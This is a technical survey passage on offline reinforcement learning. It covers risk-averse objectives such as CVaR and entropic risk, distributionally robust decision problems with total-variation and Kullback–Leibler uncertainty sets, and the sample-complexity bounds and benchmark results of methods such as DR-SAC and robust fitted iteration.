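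Training alternates between two steps. The first uses the critic's estimate of the return distribution from the start of the episode to compute a concave function h of the total return. For CVaR, this means setting the target b of the budget method to the α-quantile. The second step holds h fixed and improves the policy's average of h(return). With h fixed, the usual value equation holds for the extended states, as in the budget method. The offline versions add an imitation term or give extra weight to recorded actions that turned out well.

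For finite tabular problems with a finite horizon and live interaction, Moghimi and Ku prove that the second step converges to the best policy for the current h. They also prove that the full alternation never lowers the objective and approaches a point where the gradient vanishes, though that point need not be the optimum. In the example with the sure 3 and the gamble, an agent that always takes the sure 3 has returns of 3 and 7 with equal chance, so its 0.5-quantile is 3, which becomes the next target. Gambling does not improve the objective at that target, so the procedure stays on the plateau.

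They derive an update rule for fixed data that keeps the policy near the recorded actions, but they prove no bound on its performance. Their offline experiments used five seeds and 1,000 test episodes per policy, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. TD3BC-MC adds their method to TD3+BC. They set the risk level α to 0.1 and ω to 0.4 for the HIV task, and set both to 0.2 for the robots, which again incur random penalties.

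| Task | TD3BC-MC, mean / CVaR | TD3+BC, mean / CVaR | O-RAAC, mean / CVaR | CODAC, mean / CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 76.0 / 43.7 | 71.8 / 37.3 | 35.0 / 1.9 | 49.1 / 10.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 52.8 / 38.6 | 52.8 / 43.2 | 52.1 / 19.2 | 27.2 / 14.2 |
| Hopper | 54.2 / 43.4 | 68.3 / 56.6 | 36.5 / 27.4 | 37.7 / 26.3 |
| Walker2D | 88.7 / 81.9 | 86.3 / 69.8 | 26.0 / 6.5 | 5.7 / 3.3 |

The new method beats O-RAAC and CODAC on every task, but only the comparison with TD3+BC isolates the effect of the risk objective. That objective raised the tail score on HIV treatment and Walker2D but lowered it on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Hopper, CVaR, which the objective was meant to improve, fell by 13 points. Moghimi and Ku suspect that noisy estimates of the low quantiles are the cause. They also acknowledge that part of their method's lead over the older risk-averse methods comes from TD3+BC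 itself.

Moghimi and Ku also tested investing in US shares, gold and cash, using prices from 2005 to 2024 and holding back the last fifth for testing. The dataset came from an agent that had learned to maximise average return. Pure CVaR at α = 0.2 raised the tail score from 0.8 to 33.2, although the standard deviation across seeds was 40.6. Dividing the money equally among the three assets gave a tail score of 40.8 and a slightly higher mean. Moghimi and Ku explain that the aggressive agent had never held such a balanced portfolio, so a learner that has to stay near the data could not find it. This is another case of the coverage problem, because a risk-averse learner needs records of cautious behaviour, which an agent trained to maximise the mean may not have produced.

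### One risk measure or two

O-RAAC, CODAC, RAMAC and the spectral method all use one mechanism for missing data and another for randomness in the environment. Rigter and colleagues argue that this is needlessly complicated because a bad outcome is bad whatever caused it. If the ensemble's disagreement correctly describes the uncertainty due to missing data, the averaged model is the learner's best prediction, and applying one risk measure to it is a consistent way to choose actions. As the dataset grows to cover everything, the disagreement should vanish, leaving nested risk in the real environment. Using one measure for both also removes the need to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. In the Gaussian formula only the sum σ_A² + σ_E² matters, so attributing some of the randomness to missing data does no harm.

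Under the same formula, however, missing data has almost no effect on the learner where the environment is most random. In a deterministic environment with K = 1, a disagreement of σ_E = 1 lowers the value by 1.755. If the environment already has randomness of σ_A = 10, the same disagreement lowers it by only a further 0.09, a twentieth as much. This small penalty is correct if the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are accurate, since a little more variation hardly changes the overall risk. It is dangerous if they are too low, because training will steer the policy towards places where the model is too optimistic.

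A single parameter also can't represent a user who wants the highest average return but distrusts actions with few records, because setting α = 1 removes caution about both chance and limited data. Rigter and colleagues wanted the highest mean on the standard robot tasks, but they still needed the risk measure because training diverged on several datasets without it. Those tasks are deterministic, so caution about chance didn't reduce the average return. In a random environment, a risk-neutral user would have to give up some average return to get the same protection.

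Handling risk and limited data separately also makes a guarantee easier to state. In the algorithms of Wang and colleagues, the risk measure defines the objective, and a penalty that depends on the number of records accounts for the data. Suboptimality is then measured against a fixed objective in the real environment. In 1R2R, the objective changes with the dataset and the ensemble, so even a policy that maximised it exactly could be far from the best policy for the user's risk level.

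Rigter and colleagues concede part of this. They suggest composite risk measures, with separate levels of caution for the environment's randomness and the ensemble's disagreement, and expect these to matter if the estimates of either uncertainty are poor. Their single-model variant comes closest to a test, since it keeps the caution about randomness and drops the caution about disagreement. Its CVaR was 2.7 points lower on the currency task and 6.6 points lower on HIV treatment, both differences smaller than the variant's standard deviation across seeds. They did not test a version with two adjustable levels, so their results do not show whether separate levels would have done better.

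## Robustness to changed dynamics, learned from fixed data

The risk-averse methods above guard against bad luck and missing data, but most of them assume that the policy will act in the environment that produced the dataset. They don't allow for changes like the van's new hilly route, where worn vans break down five months in ten instead of three. In tabular problems, a policy learned from a fixed dataset can have a proven guarantee against such changes. But the dataset must cover situations that the old environment rarely produced, and the best-known bound requires far more records than maximizing average reward does. The theory covers much less for neural networks.

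### The worst case over a set of models

A robust decision problem has the usual states, actions and rewards, but it has an uncertainty set of transition probabilities where the ordinary problem has only one. To build the set, its designer starts from the nominal model, picks a distance between probability distributions and a radius ρ, and includes every distribution of the next state within ρ of the nominal one. The value of a policy is its expected return under the worst dynamics in the set. The backup becomes

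Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · min over P of Σ P(s′) V(s′),

where P ranges over the uncertainty set for state s and action a.

Total variation is the easiest distance to picture. It is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Suppose the next state is worth 0, 5 or 10 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, for a mean of 7. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary does the most damage by moving 0.1 of the probability from the best outcome to the worst. The probabilities become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the mean falls to 6.

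The minimum runs over infinitely many distributions, but a dual formula replaces it with a search over a single number. For total variation, the worst-case mean is

max over η of { E[min(V, η)] − ρ(η − V_min) },

where E is the average under the nominal model and V_min is the lowest value of any state. The number η caps the good outcomes. In the example, a cap of 5 scores 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 and a cap of 10 scores 7 − 1 = 6, which is the maximum. The formula needs only averages under the nominal model, and those are what a dataset can supply.

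Two other distances are common, and both have one-dimensional duals. In the table below, P⁰ is the nominal distribution, and the last column applies each adversary to the same example.

| Distance | Definition | Dual formula | Radius | Worst-case mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|P − P⁰\| | max over η of { E[min(V, η)] − ρ(η − V_min) } | 0.1 | 6.00 |
| χ² | Σ (P − P⁰)²/P⁰ | max over η of { E[min(V, η)] − √(ρ · Var[min(V, η)]) } | 0.1 | 5.95 |
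| Kullback–Leibler | Σ P log(P/P⁰) | max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E[e^(−V/λ)] − λρ } | 0.05 | 5.92 |

The three radii are in different units, so the similar results don't mean that the distances are interchangeable. Offline, it matters a great deal that only the total-variation adversary can give probability to outcomes that the nominal model P⁰ rules out. The χ² and Kullback–Leibler distances become infinite if P does this. Under P⁰, for example, the garage always returns a good van. With a total-variation radius of 0.2, just large enough to include the hilly route, the adversary can make the garage return a broken van one time in five, which lowers the garage's Q-value from 5.70 to 4.98. A Kullback–Leibler radius of about 0.087 also includes the hilly route, but it leaves the garage's Q-value at 5.70.

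### Rectangular sets

The backup takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is correct only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices for any other.

Rectangularity can make the worst case much too pessimistic. Suppose an agent lands in state X or state Y with equal probability, and one is worth 10 and the other 0, but nobody knows which. The agent's expected value is 5 under either possibility. A rectangular set that contains both possibilities also contains a third, in which X and Y are both worth 0, so the robust value is 0. Similarly, on the hilly route, a steep road affects good and worn vans together, but a rectangular adversary can combine the worst road for one with the worst road for the other.

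If the choices are linked, however, the worst distribution for one state depends on the adversary's choices in all the others, and the backup no longer applies. Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem proved in 2013 that even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so an efficient method almost certainly doesn't exist. Most theorists therefore treat the choices as independent and accept the extra pessimism. In return, the robust backup shrinks errors by the factor γ in each round, and some deterministic policy is optimal from every state at once, as Shi and Chi (2022) recall in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*.

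State-rectangular sets are a compromise in which the adversary chooses separately for each state but jointly for the actions in that state. Suppose it must make one of two actions earn 0 and the other 10. A policy that always picks the same action earns 0, because the adversary assigns 0 to that action, while a policy that tosses a coin earns 5 on average. The best policy may therefore need to randomise.

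### One radius stays fixed and the other shrinks

The radius ρ describes a possible change in the world. Somebody has to judge how different the new route might be, and more records from the old route don't affect that judgement. The learner also has to allow for errors in its estimate of the nominal model. It can do this with a set of models as well, but that set should shrink as data accumulate. With three possible next states, a standard inequality places the estimated probabilities within a total-variation distance of 0.155 of the true ones after 100 records, and within 0.0155 after 10,000, with 95% confidence. The hilly route is still 0.2 away from the flat one. (Some methods use a robust set purely as a form of pessimism about limited data, in which case a fixed radius would leave them too cautious forever.)

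In *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023) treat the two sources of uncertainty separately and guard against both.

1. Fit a nominal model to the dataset by maximum likelihood.
2. Collect every candidate model that is close to the fitted one on the recorded states and actions. The permitted average squared distance, ξ, falls in proportion to 1/n, up to logarithms, where n is the number of recorded episodes.
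3. Around each candidate, draw the uncertainty set with the fixed radius ρ, and find the worst value of a given policy within it.
4. Score the policy by the lowest of these values over all the candidates.
5. Return the policy with the highest score.

If the breakdown rate of worn vans is estimated from the records to be between 0.25 and 0.35, and ρ is a total-variation radius of 0.2, the algorithm plans for a rate of 0.55. As records accumulate, this rate falls towards 0.5. An algorithm with only the first kind of pessimism would end up planning for 0.3.

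### Why the errors follow the adversary

The proof starts like the one for average reward. With high probability, the true nominal model is one of the candidates, so no policy's score exceeds its true robust value. The learned policy has the highest score, so its suboptimality is at most the gap between the true robust value and the score of the best robust policy.

This gap builds up step by step. Let V* be the best policy's robust value around the true nominal model, and V its robust value around the candidate that gives the lowest score. The difference between the two worst-case backups is at most

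E†[V*(s′) − V(s′)] + error.

"Error" is the amount by which the candidate's worst-case backup of V differs from the true worst-case backup. E† is the average under the dynamics in the true uncertainty set that are worst for V. The inequality holds because the adversary could also choose these dynamics against V*, so the worst case for V* is at most the average of V* under them.

Applying the inequality at every step gives a sum of errors along a path on which the best policy chooses the actions and the adversary chooses the dynamics. Errors under nested CVaR also accumulated along a path with reweighted transitions. Blanchet and colleagues account for such a path in their assumption about the data, the step where the nested theorem of Wang and colleagues went wrong.

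### Covering the best policy under every perturbed model

The dataset comes from the old environment, but the errors that matter occur wherever the adversary can take the best policy. The learner doesn't know in advance which dynamics will turn out to be the worst, since that depends on the values it is trying to estimate. The data therefore have to cover the best robust policy under every model in the uncertainty set. Blanchet and colleagues call this robust partial coverage. Shi and Chi measure it by

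C_rob = max over s, a, h and P of min{ d*_P(s,a), 1/S } / dᵇ(s,a),

where d*_P(s,a) is the share of visits that the best robust policy makes to the pair (s,a) at step h when the dynamics are P, and dᵇ(s,a) is again the dataset's share. This is the clipped coverage coefficient of Li and colleagues with an extra maximum over models. Blanchet and colleagues average the squared ratio over the dataset, which gives a coefficient no larger than the biggest unclipped ratio.

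Even so, the condition is weaker than the full coverage that earlier robust methods needed, since the data still need not cover bad policies. The radius determines how much stronger it is than ordinary coverage. In the two-state example that refuted the nested CVaR bound, the agent stayed in the bad state with probability 0.1 at each of 19 steps. A Kullback–Leibler radius of log 10, about 2.3, lets the adversary keep it there with certainty, so C_rob is 10¹⁹, whereas the ordinary coefficient without clipping was 2. Smaller radii give smaller ratios, but these still multiply from step to step.

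Total variation can make the coefficient infinite, because it lets the adversary reach states that never appear in the data. Even if no van in the records ever broke down, the adversary can make one break down, and the dataset doesn't show what to do next. A careful behaviour policy is therefore a poor source of data for a robust learner. It avoids situations that the learned policy may face when the environment changes.

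Under robust partial coverage, Blanchet and colleagues prove for total variation that the suboptimality is at most of order

H² · √(C · log 𝒩 / n),

where C is their coverage coefficient and 𝒩 measures the size of the class of possible models. In a table, log 𝒩 is about S²A·log n. The radius doesn't appear except through C. For Kullback–Leibler sets, their bound has a further factor of e^(H/λ)/ρ, where λ is an assumed lower limit on the dual variable. With H = 20 and λ = 2, the exponential alone is about 22,000.

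The bound improves a lot if the problem has a known structure. Suppose a state consists of ten components with three possible values each, and the next value of each component depends on only two of them and the action. There are 59,049 states, so S² is about 3.5 billion. A version of the algorithm for such factored problems has a bound with 10 × 10 × 3³ = 2,700 in place of S².

The theorem establishes how much data is enough for an ideal learner, one that can find the highest-scoring policy exactly by searching over policies, candidate models and perturbations all at once. Shi and Chi, by contrast, give an algorithm that a computer can run.

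### Robust value iteration with a penalty

Their algorithm, DRVI-LCB, is pessimistic value iteration with the Kullback–Leibler dual in place of the average. It works backwards from the last step and computes

Q̂ₕ(s,a) = max{ rₕ(s,a) + max over λ of { −λ log Ê[e^(−V̂ₕ₊₁/λ)] − λρ } − bₕ(s,a), 0 },

where Ê is the average over next states under the estimated probabilities. The penalty is

bₕ(s,a) = min{ c · (H/ρ) · √(log(KHS/δ) / (P̂_min · N)), H },

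or H if the dataset has no records of the pair. K and N again count the episodes and the records of (s,a) at step h, and P̂_min is the smallest nonzero probability among the estimated transitions from that pair.

P̂_min appears because the adversary makes rare bad outcomes more likely by a large factor, so a small absolute error in a rare outcome's estimated probability can have a large effect. The estimate therefore needs a small relative error. An outcome with probability p occurs about pN times in N records, which gives a relative error of about 1/√(pN).

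Shi and Chi's main theorem states that, with probability at least 1−δ, the suboptimality under the robust objective is at most

c₀ · (H²/ρ) · √(S · C_rob · log²(KHS/δ) / (P_min · K)),

provided that K is at least c₁ log(KHS/δ)/(d_min · P′_min). P_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability along the best robust policy's actions under the nominal model, and P′_min is the same for all the actions in the data. The quantity d_min is the smallest nonzero share of any state-action pair in the data. The constants c, c₀ and c₁ don't depend on the problem, but Shi and Chi give no values for them.

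The condition on K is awkward because a single rare action in the data makes d_min small and raises the threshold, even if the best policy never takes that action. Li and colleagues' guarantee for average reward has no such threshold.

For discounted problems, the corresponding number of records is of order

S · C_rob / (P_min · (1−γ)⁴ · ρ² · ε²).

In the van example, learning for average reward required 120,000 records. The horizon, tolerance and coverage coefficient stay the same here. If the smallest relevant transition probability is 0.1 and the radius is 0.087, just large enough to include the hilly route, the formula gives about 1.6 billion records, roughly 13,000 times as many. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms.

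Part of this increase must come from the proof, because the bound grows without limit as ρ approaches zero, even though the robust problem turns into the ordinary one. For problems with a fixed horizon and a radius of at most 1/(20H), Shi and Chi prove only that the robust problem needs at least S·C_rob·H⁴/ε² recorded steps, up to a constant, which is the same form as the rate for average reward. For a much larger radius, between log(1/P_min) − 6 and log(1/P_min) − 5, they prove that every method needs at least S·C_rob·H³/(P_min·ρ²·ε²) steps. The factor 1/P_min is therefore unavoidable in that range, and the upper bound is too large by at most a factor of H² and logarithms. These lower bounds apply to horizons of at least 2e⁸, or about 5,962 steps. Between the two ranges of ρ, it remains unclear how much extra data Kullback–Leibler robustness requires.

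The choice of distance can greatly change how much data robustness requires. With total variation, the adversary can always move a share ρ of the probability to the worst state, which brings the values of all the states closer together. If D is the difference between the highest and the lowest value, then D ≤ 1 + γ(1−ρ)D, so D can't exceed 1/(1 − γ(1−ρ)). With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.2, this limit is about 3.6, compared with 10 without an adversary, and smaller differences are easier to estimate. Shi and Chi cite a 2023 analysis, by Shi and other co-authors, of learning from a simulator that can produce any transition on request. In that setting, total-variation robustness never needs more data than optimizing average reward, but χ² robustness can need far more.

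### Linear models and linked actions

The linear models used earlier for risk-averse learning also have a robust version. Each next-state distribution is a mixture of d basic distributions, weighted by the known features φ₁(s,a), …, φ_d(s,a). In 2022, Xiaoteng Ma and co-authors proposed letting the adversary perturb each of the d distributions separately, which keeps the backup simple. They gave a pessimistic algorithm for Kullback–Leibler sets, but its error bound has a factor exponential in the horizon. Zhishuai Liu and Pan Xu's *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses total variation instead and avoids this factor.

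Their penalty is proportional to

Σᵢ φᵢ · √((Λ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ),

where Λ again sums up the features in the dataset. For average reward, the corresponding penalty was √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is never larger. The difference arises because each basic distribution has its own worst case with its own cap η. The learner therefore makes d separate estimates, and their errors add up where they would otherwise partly cancel. If the weights are all 1/d and the data cover each basic distribution equally and separately, the robust penalty is larger by a factor of √d, which is 5 for d = 25.

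The suboptimality bound averages this penalty along the optimal robust policy's trajectory under the worst-case model in the uncertainty set, so the coverage condition has the same form as in the tabular case. Liu and Xu prove a lower bound that contains the same sum over the d distributions. They conclude that, with linear models, robust learning is probably harder than ordinary offline learning.

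In 2025, Zhenghao Li, Shengbo Wang and Nian Si proved that robust value iteration with state-rectangular sets needs about S·A/((1−γ)⁴ε²) records. The dependence on the number of states S, the number of actions A and the accuracy ε is the best possible. The records come from a simulator that samples every state and action equally often, so the result doesn't apply to a dataset with gaps.

### How far the proofs reach into neural networks

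Blanchet and colleagues extend their theorem to neural networks, but only to two-layer networks with at least d_X·n⁴·B⁴ hidden units, where d_X is the number of inputs, n is the number of episodes and B limits how far training may move the weights from their starting values. For the walking robot Hopper, the inputs are the state, which has 11 numbers, the action and the next state. With a thousand episodes and B = 1, the network would need more than 20 trillion hidden units. The proof relies on the fact that a network this wide behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. The guarantee also still requires an exact search over policies and models.

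Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), which Kishan Panaganti and co-authors proposed in 2022, is closer to practice. It uses the total-variation dual to train a neural critic, with a second network for the cap η. Its theory requires data that cover every policy, as Blanchet and colleagues note, but offline datasets seldom do.

In *DR-SAC*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025) adapt soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method that rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. They replace the ordinary backup with the worst case over a Kullback–Leibler set. They prove that the exact procedure converges to the best robust policy if the set of actions is finite and the nominal model is known, and they also derive a regret bound. The convergence theorem does not cover the method they tested, which has continuous actions, neural networks and an estimated model.

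The exact backup requires a separate search over the dual variable for every record. To make the method practical, Cui and colleagues instead train one network to predict the best dual variable for each state and action. In their comparison, this took less than 2% of the training time of the exact search and gave similar robustness.

DR-SAC also changes how it estimates the average inside the logarithm. In a continuous problem, each state-action pair usually occurs only once in the dataset. If the only known next state has value V, the dual formula gives V − λρ, which is highest at λ = 0, so the adversary has no effect. DR-SAC therefore trains a variational autoencoder, a network that generates several plausible next states for each record, and the adversary reweights those.

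### What DR-SAC gained in simulation

Cui and colleagues trained each method on data from an unmodified simulator, then changed the simulator and averaged the reward over 50 episodes.

- On Pendulum, DR-SAC scored 35% higher than SAC when the pendulum's length changed by 20%.
- On LunarLander, with engine power off by 20%, it scored 240, and every other method scored below 180.
- On HalfCheetah, it stayed above 6,300 when the damping of one joint varied by up to 50%, and SAC fell below 5,950.

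The headline figure is a reward 9.8 times that of SAC on LunarLander with engine power reduced by 30%. This ratio isn't very informative, because LunarLander scores can be negative and the ratio depends on where zero is set. The difference on HalfCheetah is about 6%.

DR-SAC also trained much faster than RFQI, taking 4 minutes on Cartpole compared with 93. This is mainly because RFQI takes 1,000 optimisation steps per update to find its cap, while DR-SAC takes 5 to find its dual variable. RFQI did badly on Pendulum and HalfCheetah even when the simulator was unchanged. Cui and colleagues suggest that their datasets, which contain many random actions, suit SAC better than a method that stays close to the recorded behaviour. The comparison therefore doesn't settle which kind of robustness is better.

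It's also unclear why DR-SAC became more robust. Pendulum is deterministic, so each state and action leads to exactly one next state. A Kullback–Leibler set around such a model contains only that model, whatever the radius. It therefore excludes a longer pendulum, and an exact robust planner would return the ordinary policy. Any benefit from the adversary must come from the spread of the autoencoder's predicted next states, which reflects the network's training as well as the environment. The experiments are evidence that this spread is useful, but they don't test the robust objective for which Cui and colleagues prove convergence.

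### Robust offline methods side by side

Chen, Hu and colleagues published the broadest comparison, *RobustRLlib*, in October 2026. (Their "DR-SAC" is a different method, which trains online in randomly varied simulators.) For the offline part, they trained each of eight robust and four standard methods on about a million recorded transitions per task, using three walking robots, a robotic hand that opens a door, a maze and LunarLander. They then tested the policies under 110 changes to the environment, with five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. For the walking robots, the mildest changes altered gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the largest by 40%. A score of 0 corresponds roughly to a random policy and 100 to an expert or another strong reference.

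The most useful comparison is between a robust method and the standard method it extends. The five offline methods that extend a standard method all extend IQL (implicit Q-learning), which never evaluates actions missing from the data.

| Family of offline methods | Gain over own base method (95% interval) | Methods with a base | Gain over the average standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the learning rule | +3.8 (+0.8 to +6.4) | 1 | +2.9 |
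| Change the training data | −0.1 (−2.7 to +2.1) | 1 | +7.6 |
| Generate possible futures | +2.5 (−0.3 to +4.9) | 3 | +9.8 |

Most of the generative methods' wide lead in the last column comes from IQL, and the column measures that lead against an average that includes two online methods. Their gain over IQL alone is 2.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. The only clear improvement is from ATLA-IQL, which trains against an adversary that corrupts the policy's observations.

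RFQI, the method in this comparison closest to the theory above, has no base method in the library, so the first column leaves it out. On Hopper, it ran with a total-variation radius of 0.5. Taken at face value, with γ = 0.99, that radius would limit the difference in value between the best and worst states to the reward of about two steps, a very short horizon for a robot that has to keep its balance. RAMBO also has no base method to compare against in the table, and on Walker2D it ran with its adversary switched off. The benchmark therefore can't show how much a worst-case backup adds.

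Robust methods as a group, online and offline together, scored 10.3 points higher than standard ones under the mildest changes and 5.1 points higher under the largest. Among the offline methods, those that generate possible futures did best when the dynamics changed. In separate tests on Hopper with noisy observations, disturbed actions, changed dynamics and delays, the best offline method depended on the disturbance. Methods did not reliably do best under the disturbance they were designed for, and most offline methods stayed close to their base.

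Chen, Hu and colleagues also tested RORL, their strongest robust offline method, under several disturbances at once. RORL smooths the policy and the critic around recorded states. It had an advantage on the walking robots and the door, where it trained for three million updates and most other offline methods for one million. On Hopper, they combined changes in friction, mass and motor strength with pushes, noise and a delay of 8 to 16 milliseconds. RORL's score fell to less than half its normal level, and so did that of the strongest online method. Changed dynamics lowered the score most, and the delay alone lowered it by about two thirds.

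Online robust methods gained more over their base methods, by 5.5 and 6.6 points for the two families. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets contain too little experience of the tested disturbances, and that offline methods are too cautious to make up for it. Their explanation fits the theory of robust partial coverage. Unlike an online learner, which can practise under altered gravity, an offline learner has data only from the states the robot visited under normal gravity, and a heavier robot may reach other states.

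## Where risk, robustness and pessimism become one calculation

Risk measures, adversaries and pessimism penalties all lower a backup by giving bad next states more weight than their recorded frequency. In several cases the calculations are identical, so an algorithm written for one purpose can be used for another. Its guarantee may not hold for the new purpose, though, because the amount of data needed depends on which states the reweighting makes common. This matters most for worst-case CVaR, an objective that accounts for both bad luck and changed dynamics.

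### Bounded reweighting

The dual formula for CVaR at level α describes an adversary that can make any outcome at most 1/α times as likely. Chow and colleagues apply this formula to whole trajectories and interpret the result as robustness to model errors. The adversary multiplies each transition probability by a factor, and the product of these factors along any path cannot exceed a budget η. The lowest mean return it can produce is the static CVaR at level 1/η. With η = 4, it can double the probabilities of two bad transitions on a path, but not three.

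This identity requires that the adversary's factors can depend on the path so far. Chow and colleagues write the factors as functions of the current and next state only, which isn't enough if the state omits earlier rewards. Suppose two fair tosses each give a reward of 0 or 1, and the state before the second toss doesn't record the first. The static CVaR at α = 3/4 is 2/3, the average of the returns 0, 1 and 1. An adversary without memory can lower the mean only to 5/6.

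If the limit applies separately at each step, the result is nested CVaR, and the uncertainty set is rectangular. We can also go in the other direction and turn a robust backup into a risk measure. Bennett, Kallus and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use sets in which every next state becomes at most Λ times as likely and at least 1/Λ times as likely as under the nominal distribution P. Any distribution P̃ in such a set has the form

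P̃ = (1/Λ)·P + (1 − 1/Λ)·G,

where G is another distribution. The adversary can't touch the first part. In the second, the ratio of G to P lies between 0 and (Λ − 1/Λ)/(1 − 1/Λ), which simplifies to Λ + 1. This is the limit in the dual formula for CVaR at level 1/(Λ+1), so the worst-case mean is

(1/Λ)·E[V] + (1 − 1/Λ)·CVaR at level 1/(Λ+1) of V.

Bennett and colleagues give the same formula as a lemma and credit it to earlier work. For next values of 0, 5 and 10 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, the mean is 7. With Λ = 2, the formula uses CVaR at level 1/3, which is 3.5, and gives a worst-case mean of half of 7 plus half of 3.5, or 5.25. A direct calculation gives the same result. The adversary doubles the probability of 0 to 0.2, halves that of 10 to 0.25 and leaves 0.55 for 5. Without the lower limit, the worst-case mean would be CVaR at level 1/2, which is 4.

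For the worn van, Λ = 5/3 is just large enough to include the hilly route, where the breakdown rate rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The average value of the next state falls from 4.1 to 3.5, and the Q-value of driving falls from 4.49 to 3.95.

The formula uses only averages and quantiles under the nominal model, which can be estimated from a dataset. Bennett and colleagues first estimate the relevant quantile of the next state's value and then fit the worst-case Q-value by regression. They combine this Q-value with an estimate of how often the policy would visit each state under the worst-case dynamics, relative to that state's frequency in the dataset. This makes the final value estimate less sensitive to errors in either component and, under suitable conditions, gives confidence intervals. They need this ratio even if the dataset comes from the policy being evaluated, because the worst-case dynamics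 would change how often that policy visits each state. Their method evaluates a given policy and doesn't search for the best one.

### Entropic risk as a price on changed dynamics

Entropic risk corresponds to an adversary with no fixed limit, which instead pays for every change it makes. The price is the Kullback–Leibler distance (KL) from the nominal distribution, divided by θ:

−(1/θ) log E[e^(−θV)] = min over P̃ of { mean of V under P̃ + (1/θ)·KL(P̃, P) }.

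The minimising distribution multiplies each nominal probability by e^(−θV) and rescales the results to sum to 1. For next values of 0, 5 and 10 and θ = 0.1, it raises the probability of 0 from 0.10 to 0.19 and lowers the mean from 7 to 5.80. With the penalty of 0.62 for changing the distribution, the entropic value is 6.41.

Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, prove a general version. They pair each convex risk measure, a class that includes CVaR and entropic risk, with a penalty on changed dynamics, and show that nested risk and the penalised robust problem have the same values and optimal policies. An ordinary uncertainty set is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. The Kullback–Leibler sets of the previous section therefore differ slightly from entropic risk. Because their radius is fixed, the λ in the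 dual formula, which plays the role of 1/θ, is optimised separately for each state and action, whereas nested entropic risk uses one θ throughout.

In the penalty form, the entropic value is a minimum over all models, so a policy's average return in any environment with changed dynamics is at least its entropic value minus the discounted sum of the penalties. For the van, the hilly route is a Kullback–Leibler change of 0.087. With γ = 0.9 and θ = 1, the average return on the hilly route is at most 0.79 below the entropic value computed for the old route, even if the owner drives a worn van every month. At θ = 0.1, this limit rises to 7.9 on a scale that ends at 10. Mild caution therefore gives almost no assurance here, but θ = 1 requires far more data than the mean does.

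### Robust fitted-Z iteration

Zhang and colleagues use the equivalence to build an offline algorithm for neural networks and other function classes. They first derive a formula for the policy gradient. This gradient is an average under the worst-case dynamics, but the dataset contains no samples from those dynamics, so they estimate values instead.

The entropic backup is awkward to fit by regression because a logarithm stands outside the average. A single recorded next state gives an unbiased estimate of an average, but not of its logarithm. Robust fitted-Z iteration therefore learns the quantity inside the logarithm,

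Z(s,a) = E[e^(−θV(s′))].

It proceeds as follows.

1. Start with Z equal to 1 everywhere.
2. For every record, use the current Z to compute the Q-values r(s′,a′) − (γ/θ) log Z(s′,a′) of all actions a′ in the next state s′. Take the largest, multiply it by −θ and exponentiate.
3. Fit a new Z to these targets by least squares.
4. After M rounds, choose in each state the action with the highest r(s,a) − (γ/θ) log Z(s,a).

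The second step uses the reward of every action in s′, including actions missing from the data, so the reward function must be known. In return, the method avoids the second network that robust fitted Q-iteration trains to solve its dual problem.

Zhang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1−δ the suboptimality is at most

2γ^M/(1−γ)² + (γ/θ)·e^(θ/(1−γ))·(2C/(1−γ)²)·[4√(2 log|F|/N) + 5√(2 log(8/δ)/N) + ε_c].

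Here |F| is the number of functions in the class, C is a coverage coefficient, and ε_c measures how badly the class can fail to represent a backup. The factor in front of the square brackets is smallest when θ = 1−γ, where it is about 4,900·C for γ = 0.9. With that factor, C = 10, δ = 0.05, 22,000 functions and no representation error, an accuracy of 0.5 requires about 11 trillion records. At θ = 1, the factor is about 4,000,000·C, so a representation error of 10⁻⁶ could add 4 to the bound even with unlimited data and C = 1.

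Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the exponential factor was a weakness of their proof. Bahrami and colleagues have since largely settled the question with a lower bound.

The coverage condition is demanding because C must bound the ratio of visits to data for every policy, at every step, and under all models within a Kullback–Leibler distance θ of the nominal one. Bahrami and colleagues need data only for the best policy's actions, but they need it in every state. Zhang and colleagues suggest that, with pessimism, their own condition might need to hold for only a single policy, as is the case for average reward.

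Even this condition may miss some of the dynamics that matter. In the earlier example, the next state is worth 0 with probability 1/22,000 and 10 otherwise. At θ = 1, the worst-case distribution gives the 0 a probability of about one half. Its Kullback–Leibler distance from the nominal distribution is 4.3, well outside the coverage condition's radius of 1. The penalised problem has no hard radius, so its adversary can choose distributions outside the one in the condition.

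### Robust sets in place of penalties

A robust backup can also replace the penalty that protects a learner against scarce data. The uncertainty set then surrounds the estimated model, and its radius shrinks as the dataset grows. *Achieving the Asymptotically Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xiong and Zou, 2024) compares two such sets for average reward in an unchanged environment.

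The first is a total-variation set with a radius proportional to √(S/N(s,a)), up to logarithms. Its purpose is to contain the true transition probabilities with high probability. Robust value iteration then gives a valid lower bound on the learned policy's value. The bound on the number of records is of order

S²·C/((1−γ)⁴ε²),

where C is the clipped coverage coefficient. This exceeds the best possible rate by a factor of S/(1−γ), because the set has to allow for every error in the estimated distribution, including errors that hardly affect the value.

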